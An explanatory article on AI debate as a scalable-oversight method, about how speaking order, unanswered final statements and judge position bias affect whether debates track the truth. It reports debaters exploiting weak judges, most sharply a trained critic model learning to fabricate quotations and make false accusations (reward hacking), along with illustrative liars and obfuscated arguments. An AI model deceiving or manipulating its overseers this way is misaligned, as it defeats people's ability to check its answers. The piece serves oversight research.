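# Who speaks last in AI debate, and what happens to claims nobody can answer

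## How an AI debate is run and which turns get no reply

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for questions that people can neither answer nor check unaided. It is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors.

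Developers often train language models by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. When the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, this teaches the model only to sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues noted in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Debate is meant to address this by giving the rater a second expert with a reason to find fault with the first. Irving and colleagues compared this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a strong program's move is good, but a second copy of the program can show a countermove, the first copy can answer it, and so on until the game ends and the novice only has to count the score.

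How far the comparison holds seems to depend a good deal on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges picked the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% after. Weaker language models gave mixed results as judges, and some became less accurate.

### Refuting a lie takes a turn

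In the simplest version of the 2018 proposal, both systems see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater that lies makes it easy for its opponent to win, and training should push both sides towards honesty. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may be true in some settings and false in others. In every setting, though, it assumes that the opponent still has a turn to refute the lie.

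"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which the winner depends on when the debate stops. Someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stops after the second statement picks Bali, one who stops after the third picks Alaska, and one who stops after the fourth picks Bali again. Suppose Bob's last statement is false. Alice could point this out in a fifth statement, but if the debate ends after four, she cannot reply and Bob wins.

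The debate in their example has no such cut-off. It runs until one side believes that no further statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. A debater with a good refutation would not resign, so no refutable claim would survive. But experiments and training runs need debates that end on schedule, so there must be some other reason why the final turn, the last statement before the decision, is harmless. Irving and colleagues suggest testing this by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the verdict still swings with every new statement at the end, the method is not working.

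The mathematics in the proposal puts the same point more exactly. Let *H* be the judge, *q* the question, *x* Alice's statement and *y* Bob's reply. Alice has a winning strategy in this two-statement debate when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when some *x* persuades the judge whatever *y* Bob chooses. Alice's statement has to survive every possible reply. Bob's has to survive only *H*. The arrangement is safe if *H* can check *y* alone, and the authors' formal examples meet that condition by design. In one of them Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some huge bound, and how many lie in the lower half of the range. Bob names the half where the count is wrong, Alice splits it again, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. The exchange ends on something the judge can verify. Arguments about holidays, or about most other things,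 need not end that way.

### Three rounds in two formats

Researchers run debates in two main formats. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares them, with three rounds as the default. In a sequential debate, Alice speaks first in each round and Bob sees her statement before replying. In a simultaneous debate, each debater sees only the earlier rounds when writing. The table counts how many turns the opponent has left to answer each statement.

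| Statement | Replies still possible, sequential | Replies still possible, simultaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, round 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Bob, round 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Alice, round 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob, round 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice, round 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob, round 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the sequential format, only Bob's last statement gets no reply, but in the simultaneous format neither debater can answer the other's last statement, so the judge has two unanswerable statements to weigh instead of one. The simultaneous format makes the debaters equal by reducing Bob's chances to reply. He has one fewer chance to answer each of Alice's statements, while Alice can answer him as often as before. Over three rounds, Bob's chances to reply fall from six to three, and Alice's stay at three.

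In a sequential debate of *n* rounds, Bob has *n*(*n*+1)/2 chances to reply and Alice has *n*(*n*−1)/2. Adding rounds therefore shrinks Bob's relative lead, but the last statement still gets no reply.

Experiments vary the pattern. Michael and colleagues had human debaters write their opening statements simultaneously and then speak in sequence, and the judge decided after each round whether to stop. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used six alternating turns, ending with the second speaker's rebuttal. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used three rounds, with both debaters arguing simultaneously in each.

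### Why a claim stands unrebutted

An unrebutted claim is one the judge weighs without having heard a reply. This can happen for at least three reasons. The opponent may have no turn left, may have used its turn on something else, or may have looked for the flaw and failed to find it.

All three appear, roughly, in the error analysis by Michael and colleagues, who labelled the causes of each wrong judgment in their debates. In 25% of these debates, the judge had stopped after the opening round, before either side could answer the other. In 21%, the honest debater had not responded to the other side's case. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to bring out important evidence from the source text, which is the closest match to a missed flaw. The percentages are based on only about two dozen debates, and the categories overlap, so they show the variety of causes but little more.

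The distinction matters because debate encourages the judge to treat silence as evidence. Michael and colleagues noticed that a lone expert trying to persuade a judge quoted more source text per round than two debaters did together. They attribute this to a claim becoming more credible when an opponent fails to refute it, so that a debater needs less quotation to support it. Treating silence this way accounts for much of debate's efficiency, but it is reasonable only when the opponent could have replied.

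Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a city can safely keep an old bridge open. Alice argues that it can, and she is right. The debate is sequential, and in the last statement Bob writes that an inspection in March found cracks in 14 of the bridge's 40 cables. No such inspection took place. Alice has records that would let her disprove the claim in one sentence, but she has no turns left, and the judge doesn't have the records.

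By Bayes' rule, silence should change the judge's odds that the figure is genuine by the factor

P(silence | figure genuine) / P(silence | figure false).

Suppose the judge starts at even odds that Bob's figure is genuine, and that Bob had used it in round two, with Alice still to speak. If Alice would challenge a false figure nine times in ten and a genuine one only one time in ten, her silence multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, and the judge should be 90% confident in the figure. If she has other points to answer under a word limit and would challenge a false figure only four times in ten, the factor drops to 0.9/0.6 and the confidence to 60%. If the figure is surrounded by so much material that she would catch a false one only twice in ten, the confidence is 53%. (The extreme case is an obfuscated argument, which is known to be flawed somewhere but is too large for the opponent to locate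 the flaw.) In the actual debate, Bob used the figure in the final turn, so Alice could not reply whether it was genuine or not. The factor is 1, and the judge should stay at 50%. A judge who treated her silence as in the first case would be 90% confident in a figure Bob invented, which is 40 percentage points too high.

The numbers are made up, but the conditions behind them have some support. According to Econlib's *Silent Signals* (2006), an argument from silence works if people who know something generally do better by speaking and people who don't know it do better by keeping quiet. A student who doesn't mention Tolstoy in a mathematics exam hasn't shown ignorance of him, since mentioning him would take time and earn no marks. A debater with a tight word limit is often in the same position. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, exposing one flaw in the opponent's case is enough, and the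 judge, unlike judges of competitive debates, should not penalise a debater for leaving the rest unanswered, so an unanswered point concedes very little.

Accuracy also has to matter to the silent party. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* explains the inference by a conflict between what a source wants its audience to believe and outside constraints on what it can say, such as the need to be accurate. Alice would deny everything if there were no penalty for denying genuine figures, and the judge would then learn little from a denial or a silence.

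The judge might consider the timing instead. Cracked cables would have been worth mentioning in round one, so raising them late looks suspicious. But Bob may have needed the figure only to answer something Alice wrote in round three, and a judge who ignores everything new in a final turn will also ignore honest rebuttals.

### What the last speaker gains

The last-mover advantage is the gain in winning chances or payoff that a debater gets from speaking last instead of first. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) attributes this advantage in sequential debate to an extra opportunity to attack and a final word that nobody can refute. Another possible cause is the judge's memory, where the last statement may be freshest. The size of the advantage is disputed. Carro and colleagues found a clear bias towards the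 second debater, but Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference between the formats. Each possible cause calls for a different remedy, and a win rate alone cannot show which one is at work.

If the trouble is that Bob has seen everything Alice wrote, simultaneous turns cure it.

A judge shows a recency effect when what it heard last influences it more, and a primacy effect when what it heard first does. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the text. The natural remedy is to vary the order, as Khan and colleagues did by having their model judges assess every debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time. This works only for simultaneous debates. In a sequential debate, Bob responds to what Alice has just written, so swapping their statements would make the exchange incoherent, as Carro and colleagues point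 out.

The lack of a reply to final turns is harder to fix, because it remains whether debaters change the speaking order or speak simultaneously. One approach is to restrict what a final turn may contain. Liu and colleagues forbade new evidence in rebuttals, which would have ruled out Bob's cables, but a debater could still give old evidence a new and misleading interpretation. Another approach is to let the judge check claims without the opponent's help. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debaters argued about a story the judge could not read, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Such a tool can detect an invented quotation in any turn, including the last, but not a bad inference from a real one.

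The obvious way to answer the last speaker is to give the other side one more turn. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution and speaks last. They then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to under fifty words. Bob learned to fabricate quotations and to accuse Alice falsely of misreading the problem, which easily swayed the judge. When the researchers added a rebuttal by Alice, the judge's verdicts held up better as training went on, and Alice's solutions were nearly as accurate as they had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. However, Alice, who now spoke last, began using bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob.

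With the normal judge, the same rebuttal gave no advantage in preliminary runs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) likewise found that removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference on programming and logic tasks, where the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. Debate helped on those tasks when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge treated the critic's speech as claims to verify. It did not help when the judge took the speech as testimony. Together, the two studies suggest that a right of reply helps most when the judge cannot check the last statement without help, which is the situation debate is meant for.

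Irving and colleagues also proposed ways to compensate for the final turn without changing it. The same two systems could debate a question twice, each speaking first once, with the judge deciding who did better overall. Or the disadvantaged side could receive bonus points, as the second player does in Go. Either remedy would even out the chances of winning, but the judge still wouldn't learn from it that the March inspection never happened.

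## The 2018 pixel game and mathematical models of the last argument

In the bridge debate, Bob won with a figure he had made up. In the one experiment in the 2018 debate proposal, the debaters cannot state anything false, yet the player who moves last still does better. Irving and colleagues ran it on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two programs see a whole image, and the judge at first sees none of it. The honest player argues for the digit that is really there, and the liar argues for a different one. They take turns revealing single pixels until the judge has four, or six in a second version, and the judge decides from those.

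The judge is a small neural network that the researchers trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. The researchers then left the judge unchanged, and they did not train the players at all. Each player chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries thousands of continuations and favours the moves that turn out best, and it could query the judge freely while searching. The results should therefore be fairly close to what ideal players would achieve against this judge.

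In a sample game that Irving and colleagues published alongside the paper, the image shows a 5. Alice claims it is a 6 and uncovers pixels along the curve at the bottom, where the stroke could belong to a 6. Bob defends the 5 by uncovering pixels at the top right, where most sixes have no stroke. Every pixel is genuine, so Alice deceives only by choosing which ones to show.

The researchers played the game with and without precommitment, a rule that makes a debater state a claim before the exchange and forbids changing it later. Without precommitment, the judge picks the likeliest of all ten digits, and the liar wins if that digit is wrong. With it, the liar declares a digit before either player reveals a pixel, and the judge compares only the two declared digits. To still give the liar its best lie, the researchers played a game for each of the nine possible lies and counted a win for the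 liar if any of them worked. The table shows how often the honest player won.

| Pixels | First to move | Honest wins, no precommitment | Honest wins, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

In every pair of rows, the honest player does better when the liar moves first and the honest player last. The judge sees only the finished set of pixels, not the order in which they were chosen, so a recency effect cannot be the cause. The gap measures the advantage of seeing more of the opponent's moves and leaving the opponent no chance to answer.

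Precommitment shrinks that gap from 17.4 percentage points to 2.9 with four pixels, and from 14.1 to 3.0 with six. This is probably because a liar that hasn't declared a digit can use the last pixel to tip the judge towards whichever wrong digit the visible pixels resemble by then. Once the liar has declared a 6, only pixels that suggest a 6 can help it. Declaring a digit doesn't restrict the honest player, because its claim would have stayed the same anyway.

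Part of the drop, though, occurs because declared liars win so seldom that there is less room for a gap. With four pixels, an undeclared liar wins 49.0% of games when it moves last and 31.6% when it moves first, so it wins about 50% more often moving last. A declared liar wins 16.2% and 13.3%, so it still wins about 20% more often moving last. With six pixels, a declared liar wins nearly a third more often moving last.

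Some lies also survived because the opponent had no suitable reply. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and Irving and colleagues suspect this is because players may uncover only non-black pixels. The natural way to refute an 8 is to show black where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules don't allow that, however many turns a player gets.

*An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate* describes a later variant that deliberately gives one player the last move. Player A picks a digit and uncovers small squares of the image. Player B defends no digit, tries only to lower the judge's confidence in A's, and always moves last. A's best plan is then to pick a digit that will hold up against whatever B shows. A's choice recovered about 95% of the accuracy of a classifier that sees the whole image, compared with about 90% for consultancy, in which a lone adviser picks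 both the digit and the squares. (*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* sets up a similar comparison.) B's advantage improves accuracy here because the score depends on the digit A chooses in anticipation of B's reply. The judge's own verdict can become less accurate, since B may also persuade the judge to reject correct answers, so the paper proposes using such debates only in training.

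### Stealing a strategy

Irving and colleagues give a short strategy-stealing argument that moving second in the pixel game is never worse than moving first. Suppose Alice has a plan that wins when she moves first, whatever Bob does. If she moves second instead, she can ignore the pixel Bob has just uncovered and play her planned opening. After his second pixel she answers his first, and she stays one move behind for the rest of the game. At the end the judge sees the same pixels as if she had moved first, so she wins.

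If Bob uncovers the pixel her plan calls for next, she can uncover any other pixel and pretend that Bob chose it. Her plan beats every choice Bob could make, including that one.

The argument shows who has the advantage but not how large it is, and it holds only if the order of the statements doesn't affect the judge. A judge of spoken or written debates may not meet this condition. If the opening statement affects how the judge interprets everything after it, Alice gets a different result by giving the same speech second. Liu and colleagues found that their human judges favoured the first speaker.

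### Quantifiers, and when to stop

The formula for a two-statement debate extends to any length:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

Each "there is" (∃) stands for a statement by Alice and each "for all" (∀) for one by Bob. *H* is a judge that can do only quick calculations. With no statements, *H* can settle questions that a fast algorithm could answer. With one statement, it can settle those whose answers are hard to find but quick to check. Each further turn adds harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, *H* can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy for what ideal debaters could do and do not expect trained systems to reach it.

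Without precommitment, the liar's digit is whichever wrong one scores highest after the last pixel, so in this notation the choice of lie comes at the end of the row. Precommitment moves that choice to the front, so a single lie must work against every defence.

*H* comes after the last quantifier, and as in the prime-counting example, an unanswered final statement does no harm if *H* can check it. Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to simulations. Suppose the question is what state a deterministic system, such as a model of planetary motion, will be in after 1,024 steps. After choosing a half ten times, Bob is left with a single step, say from 300 to 301, which the judge can run. If Alice has been honest throughout, the judge will find that step correct whichever halves Bob chose.

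Checking one step settles a debate only if a wrong answer must contain a wrong step. If the system has random noise, a dishonest Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final state is very improbable. The judge will then accept any step Bob points to. Irving and colleagues left open how to design a natural protocol for such cases.

Debates about holidays have no such final test, so the 2018 proposal relies on its rule that a debate continues until one side resigns. The judge may not end it early, even if they feel sure of the answer.

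A debater may not change her answer during the debate. If Alice proposes Alaska, her opponent proposes Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, she has conceded that Bali beats Alaska and should lose. This rule keeps a debate on one line of argument, so Irving and colleagues expect debates to be short.

The rule's weakness is that nobody has to resign. If only winning counts, a debater who is behind loses nothing by making one more statement. Irving and colleagues note that Go players in that position start large fights, which lower their expected score but raise their chance of winning, and that a debater might do the same by misleading the judge. They suggest graded scores, so that debaters lose points for reckless moves. They also want the judge to reward a debater who admits that there are too few turns to settle the question, provided the debater can defend this admission against the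 opponent.

### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a model that gives an exact formula for the value of arguing last. In their "feature debate", a world is a long list of numbers, called features, and the question is the value of some function *f* of those features, between 0 and 1. For example, the list could be an MNIST image and the question "Is this a 5?" Both debaters know the whole list. They choose answers *a*₁ and *a*₂ simultaneously, and one debater is picked at random to argue first. They then take turns revealing features until each has revealed *N*.

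The model leaves out lies about features, on the grounds that the opponent could point one out and the judge could check it. The judge knows how likely each possible world was beforehand, updates correctly on each feature, and ends with an expected value for *f*, written *f̂*. The first debater's payoff is

|*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|,

and the second's is the same number with the opposite sign. So each wants *f̂* to end near its own answer and far from the other one.

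With the answers fixed, one debater pushes *f̂* up and the other pushes it down. If the one pushing down argues last, and both play perfectly, *f̂* ends at

*D* = max min … max min *f̂*,

where each max or min is the choice of one feature. If the one pushing up argues last, it ends at

*U* = min max … min max *f̂*.

*D* is never greater than *U*, because whoever chooses second already knows the first choice. Arguing last can therefore help a debater in this model but never hurt.

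The best answers are exactly the numbers from *D* to *U* (Kovařík and Carey, Lemma 8). If both answers are in that range, whichever debater argues last can pull *f̂* to its own end of the range and gain |*a*₁ − *a*₂|, the last-mover advantage (Corollary 11). Since the order is random, these gains cancel out on average. An answer outside the range does worse on average than one inside it. None of this depends on the true value of *f*, so if the truth lies outside the range, a debater who tells it should expect to lose.

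In a small example of this, *f* is the exclusive-or of two features, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Each feature independently has a prior probability of 0.1 of being 1. Both are in fact 1, so the true answer is 0. The debaters may also reveal irrelevant features, which amounts to passing.

Before the debate, the judge's expected value *f̂* is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the debate reveals only one of the two features, the judge learns that it is 1. Then *f* is 1 unless the other feature is also 1, so *f̂* rises to 0.9. If the debate reveals both, *f̂* drops to 0.

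Suppose each side gets one argument and the liar, who wants *f̂* high, goes first. If she reveals one of the two features, the honest debater reveals the other and *f̂* falls to 0, so she does better to pass. The honest debater then passes too, because revealing a single feature would only help her, and the judge ends at 0.18. If the honest debater goes first instead, the liar passes if he reveals a feature and reveals one herself if he passes. The judge ends at 0.9 either way.

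| Arguments per side | Honest debater argues last | Liar argues last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

With one argument each, the best answers range from 0.18 to 0.9, which excludes the true answer, 0. If the honest debater answers 0 and the opponent answers 0.5, then *f̂* is 0.9 when the opponent argues last, and the opponent gains 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. When the honest debater argues last, *f̂* is 0.18 and he gains only 0.32 − 0.18 = 0.14. Averaged over the two orders, the honest debater loses 0.18 per debate.

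If both debaters know in advance who will argue last, the last debater can guarantee an average payoff of 0.36, half the width of the range, by choosing at random between two wrong answers, 0.18 and 0.9.

With two arguments each, the honest debater can reveal both features whatever the liar does, so the judge ends at 0 regardless of who argues last. More generally, Kovařík and Carey prove that optimal play gives the right answer if each side has at least as many arguments as there are relevant features, because either side can then reveal all the relevant features alone. With even one argument fewer, this result can fail. The rarer the features, the larger the judge's error can be. With a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.1, a one-argument debate ends at about 0.02 or 0.99, depending only on who argues last.

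In another of Kovařík and Carey's constructions, a world contains an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix for it. Before anyone mentions either, the judge rightly ignores both. When a debater reveals the problem, *f̂* falls to 0, and it recovers only if the other side uses an argument to reveal the fix. Kovařík and Carey use this to show how a debater can stall. The same move is much more effective in the final turn, because the other side can no longer reveal the fix. Alice's passport objection to Bali works this way if the debate stops before Bob can mention the expedited service. Her objection is true and the judge could have checked it, but it misleads the judge without Bob's reply, which is also true.

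### Reversing the order as a test

If the truth lies exactly halfway between *D* and *U*, the judge can be off by (*U* − *D*)/2, and if it lies anywhere else, the judge can be off by more. In the exclusive-or example, the worst-case error must therefore be at least 0.36, and it is actually 0.9. Kovařík and Carey draw the practical rule that if reversing the order of argument significantly changes the payoffs, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Irving and colleagues' results fit this rule reasonably well, though they cover only four settings of a single toy game. The honest player won between 60% and 74% of games on average in the two settings with large gaps, and between 85% and 89% in the two with small ones.

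Reversing the order can expose a bad debate if the gap is large, but a small gap doesn't show that the debate is good. Suppose *f* is 1 only if ten features are all 1, each with probability one half, and in this world they all are. Each side has seven arguments. The honest debater reveals seven of the ten features, the opponent talks about something irrelevant, and the judge puts the chance that the remaining three are all 1 at one in eight. The judge is then 0.875 away from the truth whoever goes last, so the gap is zero.

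The rule also assumes perfect debaters and an unbiased judge. Weak debaters may fail to use the last turn even when it offers an advantage. With a real judge, a gap may come from position bias alone.

### Why independent evidence removes the advantage

For one class of questions the order of argument stops mattering altogether. Sometimes the arguments on each side are independent pieces of evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car, or reads questionnaires from people who have never met. Kovařík and Carey model this by making the features independent of one another once the answer to the question is given. The judge's belief, written as log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the answer is yes), is then a plain sum:

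final log-odds = prior log-odds + ev₁ + ev₂ + … + ev₂*ₙ*,

where each ev is the strength of one argument, positive if it favours yes and negative if it favours no.

An argument adds the same amount whenever it is made, so each debater uses its strongest ones. If Alice's two best arguments are worth 3 and 2, and Bob's are worth 2.5 and 1.5, the judge ends 1 above the prior whatever order the arguments come in. *D* therefore equals *U*, and the last-mover advantage is zero.

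The exclusive-or example breaks this condition. Revealing one feature there raises *f̂* from 0.18 to 0.9, but revealing the same feature after the other one lowers it from 0.9 to 0. Which side an argument helps depends on what the judge has already heard, and the last speaker chooses an argument knowing all of it. Rebuttals depend on earlier arguments in the same way. The news about expedited passports is irrelevant until someone has raised the passport problem. So the independence result applies to debates in which the two sides present separate considerations, but it has little bearing on the rebuttals that a right of reply exists to allow.

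Even when the arguments are independent, the verdict can still be wrong. Suppose Alice has two arguments worth 3 each, and Bob has ten worth 1 each. From even odds, the full evidence puts the log-odds at −4, a probability of about 2%. If each side may give only two arguments, the judge ends at +4, or about 98%, whatever the order. The judge is badly wrong because he never heard eight of Bob's arguments.

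However, independence does allow a stopping rule that doesn't require either debater to resign. If the debaters give their strongest arguments first, each debater's later arguments can be no stronger than their latest one. Suppose the midpoint between the two answers is at log-odds 0, and the judge is at +2.5 after three of five rounds. If Bob's latest argument was worth 1, his remaining two can lower this by at most 2, to +0.5. The judge would still be above the midpoint, so stopping now doesn't change the outcome.

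### A listener who designs the rules

The judge in feature debate naively treats the revealed features as randomly chosen, even though a debater chose them. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) studied a listener who takes the debater's choice into account in *Debates and Decisions*, seventeen years before the AI debate proposal.

Their listener has to choose between two outcomes. Alice favours one and Bob favours the other. Each of five aspects of the situation supports one outcome, and the right choice is the one that most aspects support. Alice and Bob know all five aspects, and the listener knows none. The only thing a debater can do is prove that an aspect supports his or her side, so again nobody can lie. The debate allows two arguments in total. The listener announces a rule beforehand for which arguments will win, and counts the mistakes it produces across the 32 possible combinations of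 the five aspects. The table gives the fewest mistakes possible under any rule.

| Procedure | Fewest mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater gives two arguments | 4 |
| Both give one argument at the same time | 5 |
| One gives an argument, then the other replies | 3 |

When only Alice speaks, a listener who accepts any two arguments makes ten mistakes, one for each way in which exactly two aspects can favour her. The listener makes fewer mistakes by requiring that her two arguments either both come from aspects 1, 2 and 3 or be aspects 4 and 5. Alice can always meet this demand if three or more aspects favour her, but if only two do, she can meet it in just four of the ten cases, so the listener makes four mistakes.

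When Alice and Bob speak at the same time, one of the best rules places the five aspects on a circle. Bob wins if the aspect he names is next to the one Alice names. Suppose aspects 1 and 2 favour Alice and the other three favour Bob, so Bob ought to win. If Alice names 1, he needs to name 5, and if she names 2, he needs to name 3. He has to guess, and he is wrong half the time. Bob has to guess like this in ten of the 32 combinations, so the rule makes five mistakes on average. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule for simultaneous arguments does better.

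If Bob speaks second, he no longer has to guess. This alone doesn't help the listener, however. Under the same circle rule, Bob would now win the five coin tosses he deserved to win and also the five that Alice deserved, leaving five mistakes as before. The improvement comes from a new rule that fits the order. In Glazer and Rubinstein's version, Bob wins only with one of these replies:

| Alice proves that she has | Bob must prove that he has |
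|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | 2 |
| Aspect 2 | 3 or 5 |
| Aspect 3 | 4 |
| Aspect 4 | 2 or 5 |
| Aspect 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose Alice proves aspect 1 and Bob answers with aspect 4. Bob knew he needed aspect 2 and did not produce it, so the listener can infer that aspect 2 favours Alice, and learns three aspects from two arguments. In a simultaneous debate, Bob would not have known which aspect the listener wanted from him, so the listener could have inferred much less from his failure to name aspect 2. An argument from silence requires that the speaker had both the opportunity and a reason to speak, which a fixed order gives the second speaker and simultaneous turns do not.

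Bob gains nothing overall from having the last word under this rule. Two of the three mistakes favour Alice and one favours Bob, so Alice wins 17 of the 32 combinations and Bob wins 15, when each deserves to win 16. In feature debate the last speaker can gain because the judge takes whatever comes last at face value, whereas here the listener has decided in advance what would count as an answer.

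Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already listen somewhat like this. They asked 38 students in Tel Aviv to imagine a debate about whether education is improving in the world's capitals. The opponent has just shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and there is time to reply with good news from only one city. Half the students chose Manila, although good news from Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels would be equally strong evidence. In a second group, where the opponent's example was Amsterdam instead of Bangkok, 78% chose Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein's interpretation is that a speaker who answers Bangkok with a city other than Manila seems to admit that education got worse in Manila too.

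The best rule is difficult to use in practice because nobody could justify its table of replies in ordinary language. If the listener can only distinguish Far Eastern cities from others, and asks for a reply of the same kind as the argument, the number of mistakes rises to seven, which is more than when one side speaks alone. A listener who hasn't publicly committed to a rule can also end up with seven mistakes, because more than one pattern of speaking and interpreting is stable. So a fixed speaking order beats simultaneous turns only if the listener's rule makes good use of the order.

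Under the best rules, mistakes arise only when the aspects split three to two. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) shows that simultaneous turns can work almost perfectly when one side has far more evidence. In its example, two economists debate whether raising the minimum wage helps productivity. One can cite 32 supporting episodes and the other 8, but a politician has time for only four from each. The first economist can put together 35,960 sets of four, and the second 70.

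Before the debate, the politician randomly marks about one in 220 of the possible sets as preferred and announces which ones they are. The first economist will then have around 160 preferred sets to choose from, and the second will usually have none. A preferred set beats any other, and if both economists produce one, a random table that the politician has also published decides between them. With a suitable choice of table and preferred sets, the politician backs the wrong economist less than 0.01% of the time, even though neither economist has the last word.

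The scheme depends on the economists knowing each other's evidence. If they don't, the guaranteed error shrinks only in proportion to the ratio between the numbers of available arguments. Finding a flawless rule is also hard in general. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check.

Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a two-move debate that always picks the right winner, if the first speaker may claim more than she proves. Alice lists three aspects that she says favour her. Bob wins if he can prove that one of them favours him. If Alice deserves to win, she can list three true ones and Bob has no reply. If she does not, any list of three must contain a false one, and Bob can point to it. As in the simulation example, Alice commits herself to a complete claim and Bob can use the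 last word only to show a fault in it. Bob has to know where the fault is, and *AI safety via debate* also assumes that debaters can find such faults. Later protocols are meant to reward honesty without assuming so much. Under the one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

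## Language models as judges of turn-by-turn and simultaneous debates

The judge in feature debate gives each argument its proper weight, regardless of order. Language models don't reliably do this. Their verdicts can change when the same text appears in a different place, so a debater who speaks last may gain from position as well as from the chance to answer everything said before. Most experiments with language-model judges don't separate these two effects.

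### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human debates

*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) reports an early test that is now dated, because its judges were the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models judged written debates of three to five rounds between users of debate.org, where other users had voted on who argued more convincingly. The side against the motion (Con) spoke last in about 78% of debates and won between 55% and 63% of them, depending on the number of rounds. A rule that always named the last speaker as the winner was right 67.5% of the time, slightly more often than LLaMA2-70B, an open model that read the debates.

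Voters may have favoured the last speaker, or Con may usually have had the better case. To control for this, Liu, Liu and He selected 1,300 debates in which Pro and Con spoke last equally often and the last speaker won the vote exactly half the time. A judge that agreed with the voters would therefore pick the last speaker in 50% of these debates. GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker more often than that with every pair of labels the researchers used for the two sides.

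| Labels for Pro and Con | Verdicts when Pro spoke last | Verdicts when Con spoke last | Last speaker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 389 Pro, 253 Con | 215 Pro, 427 Con | 63.6% |
| P and C | 408 Pro, 245 Con | 184 Pro, 460 Con | 66.9% |
| 1 and −1 | 238 Pro, 409 Con | 70 Pro, 575 Con | 62.9% |
| Pro and Con | 399 Pro, 218 Con | 248 Pro, 426 Con | 63.9% |

GPT-4 had the same bias in a much weaker form. It chose the last speaker in 53% to 55% of the debates and also leaned towards the last speaker in a small set of 52 transcribed live debates.

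Two other biases could have distorted these counts. After the transcript, the prompt asked the model to choose between the two sides' labels, and both models favoured whichever label was listed second. They also preferred some labels to others. When the researchers swapped the labels 1 and −1 between the sides, GPT-3.5 picked a different winner in 589 debates, and in 556 of those it picked the side labelled −1 both times.

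Liu, Liu and He measured each of these biases separately by varying one factor at a time. To test speaking order, they listed Pro first in every question and compared only debates with the same labels. A preference for the second option or for "−1" then helps Con equally whether Con speaks first or last, so neither preference can explain a difference between the two orders. In the third row of the table, Con won most of the verdicts even when Pro spoke last, but Pro's total fell from 238 to 70 when Con spoke last.

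However, the 50% baseline is only as neutral as the voters. If the voters also favoured last speakers, the last speakers in the balanced set must have argued slightly worse than their opponents on average, so the models' bias is larger than it looks. The test also can't distinguish a recency effect from a tendency to value final rebuttals more than the voters did.

### Why average accuracy can hide an order effect

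Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared the two formats. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and logic, and most of the judges were weaker models. Judge accuracy did not differ significantly between turn-by-turn and simultaneous debates. The researchers took this as a sign that the second speaker's extra reply is unimportant.

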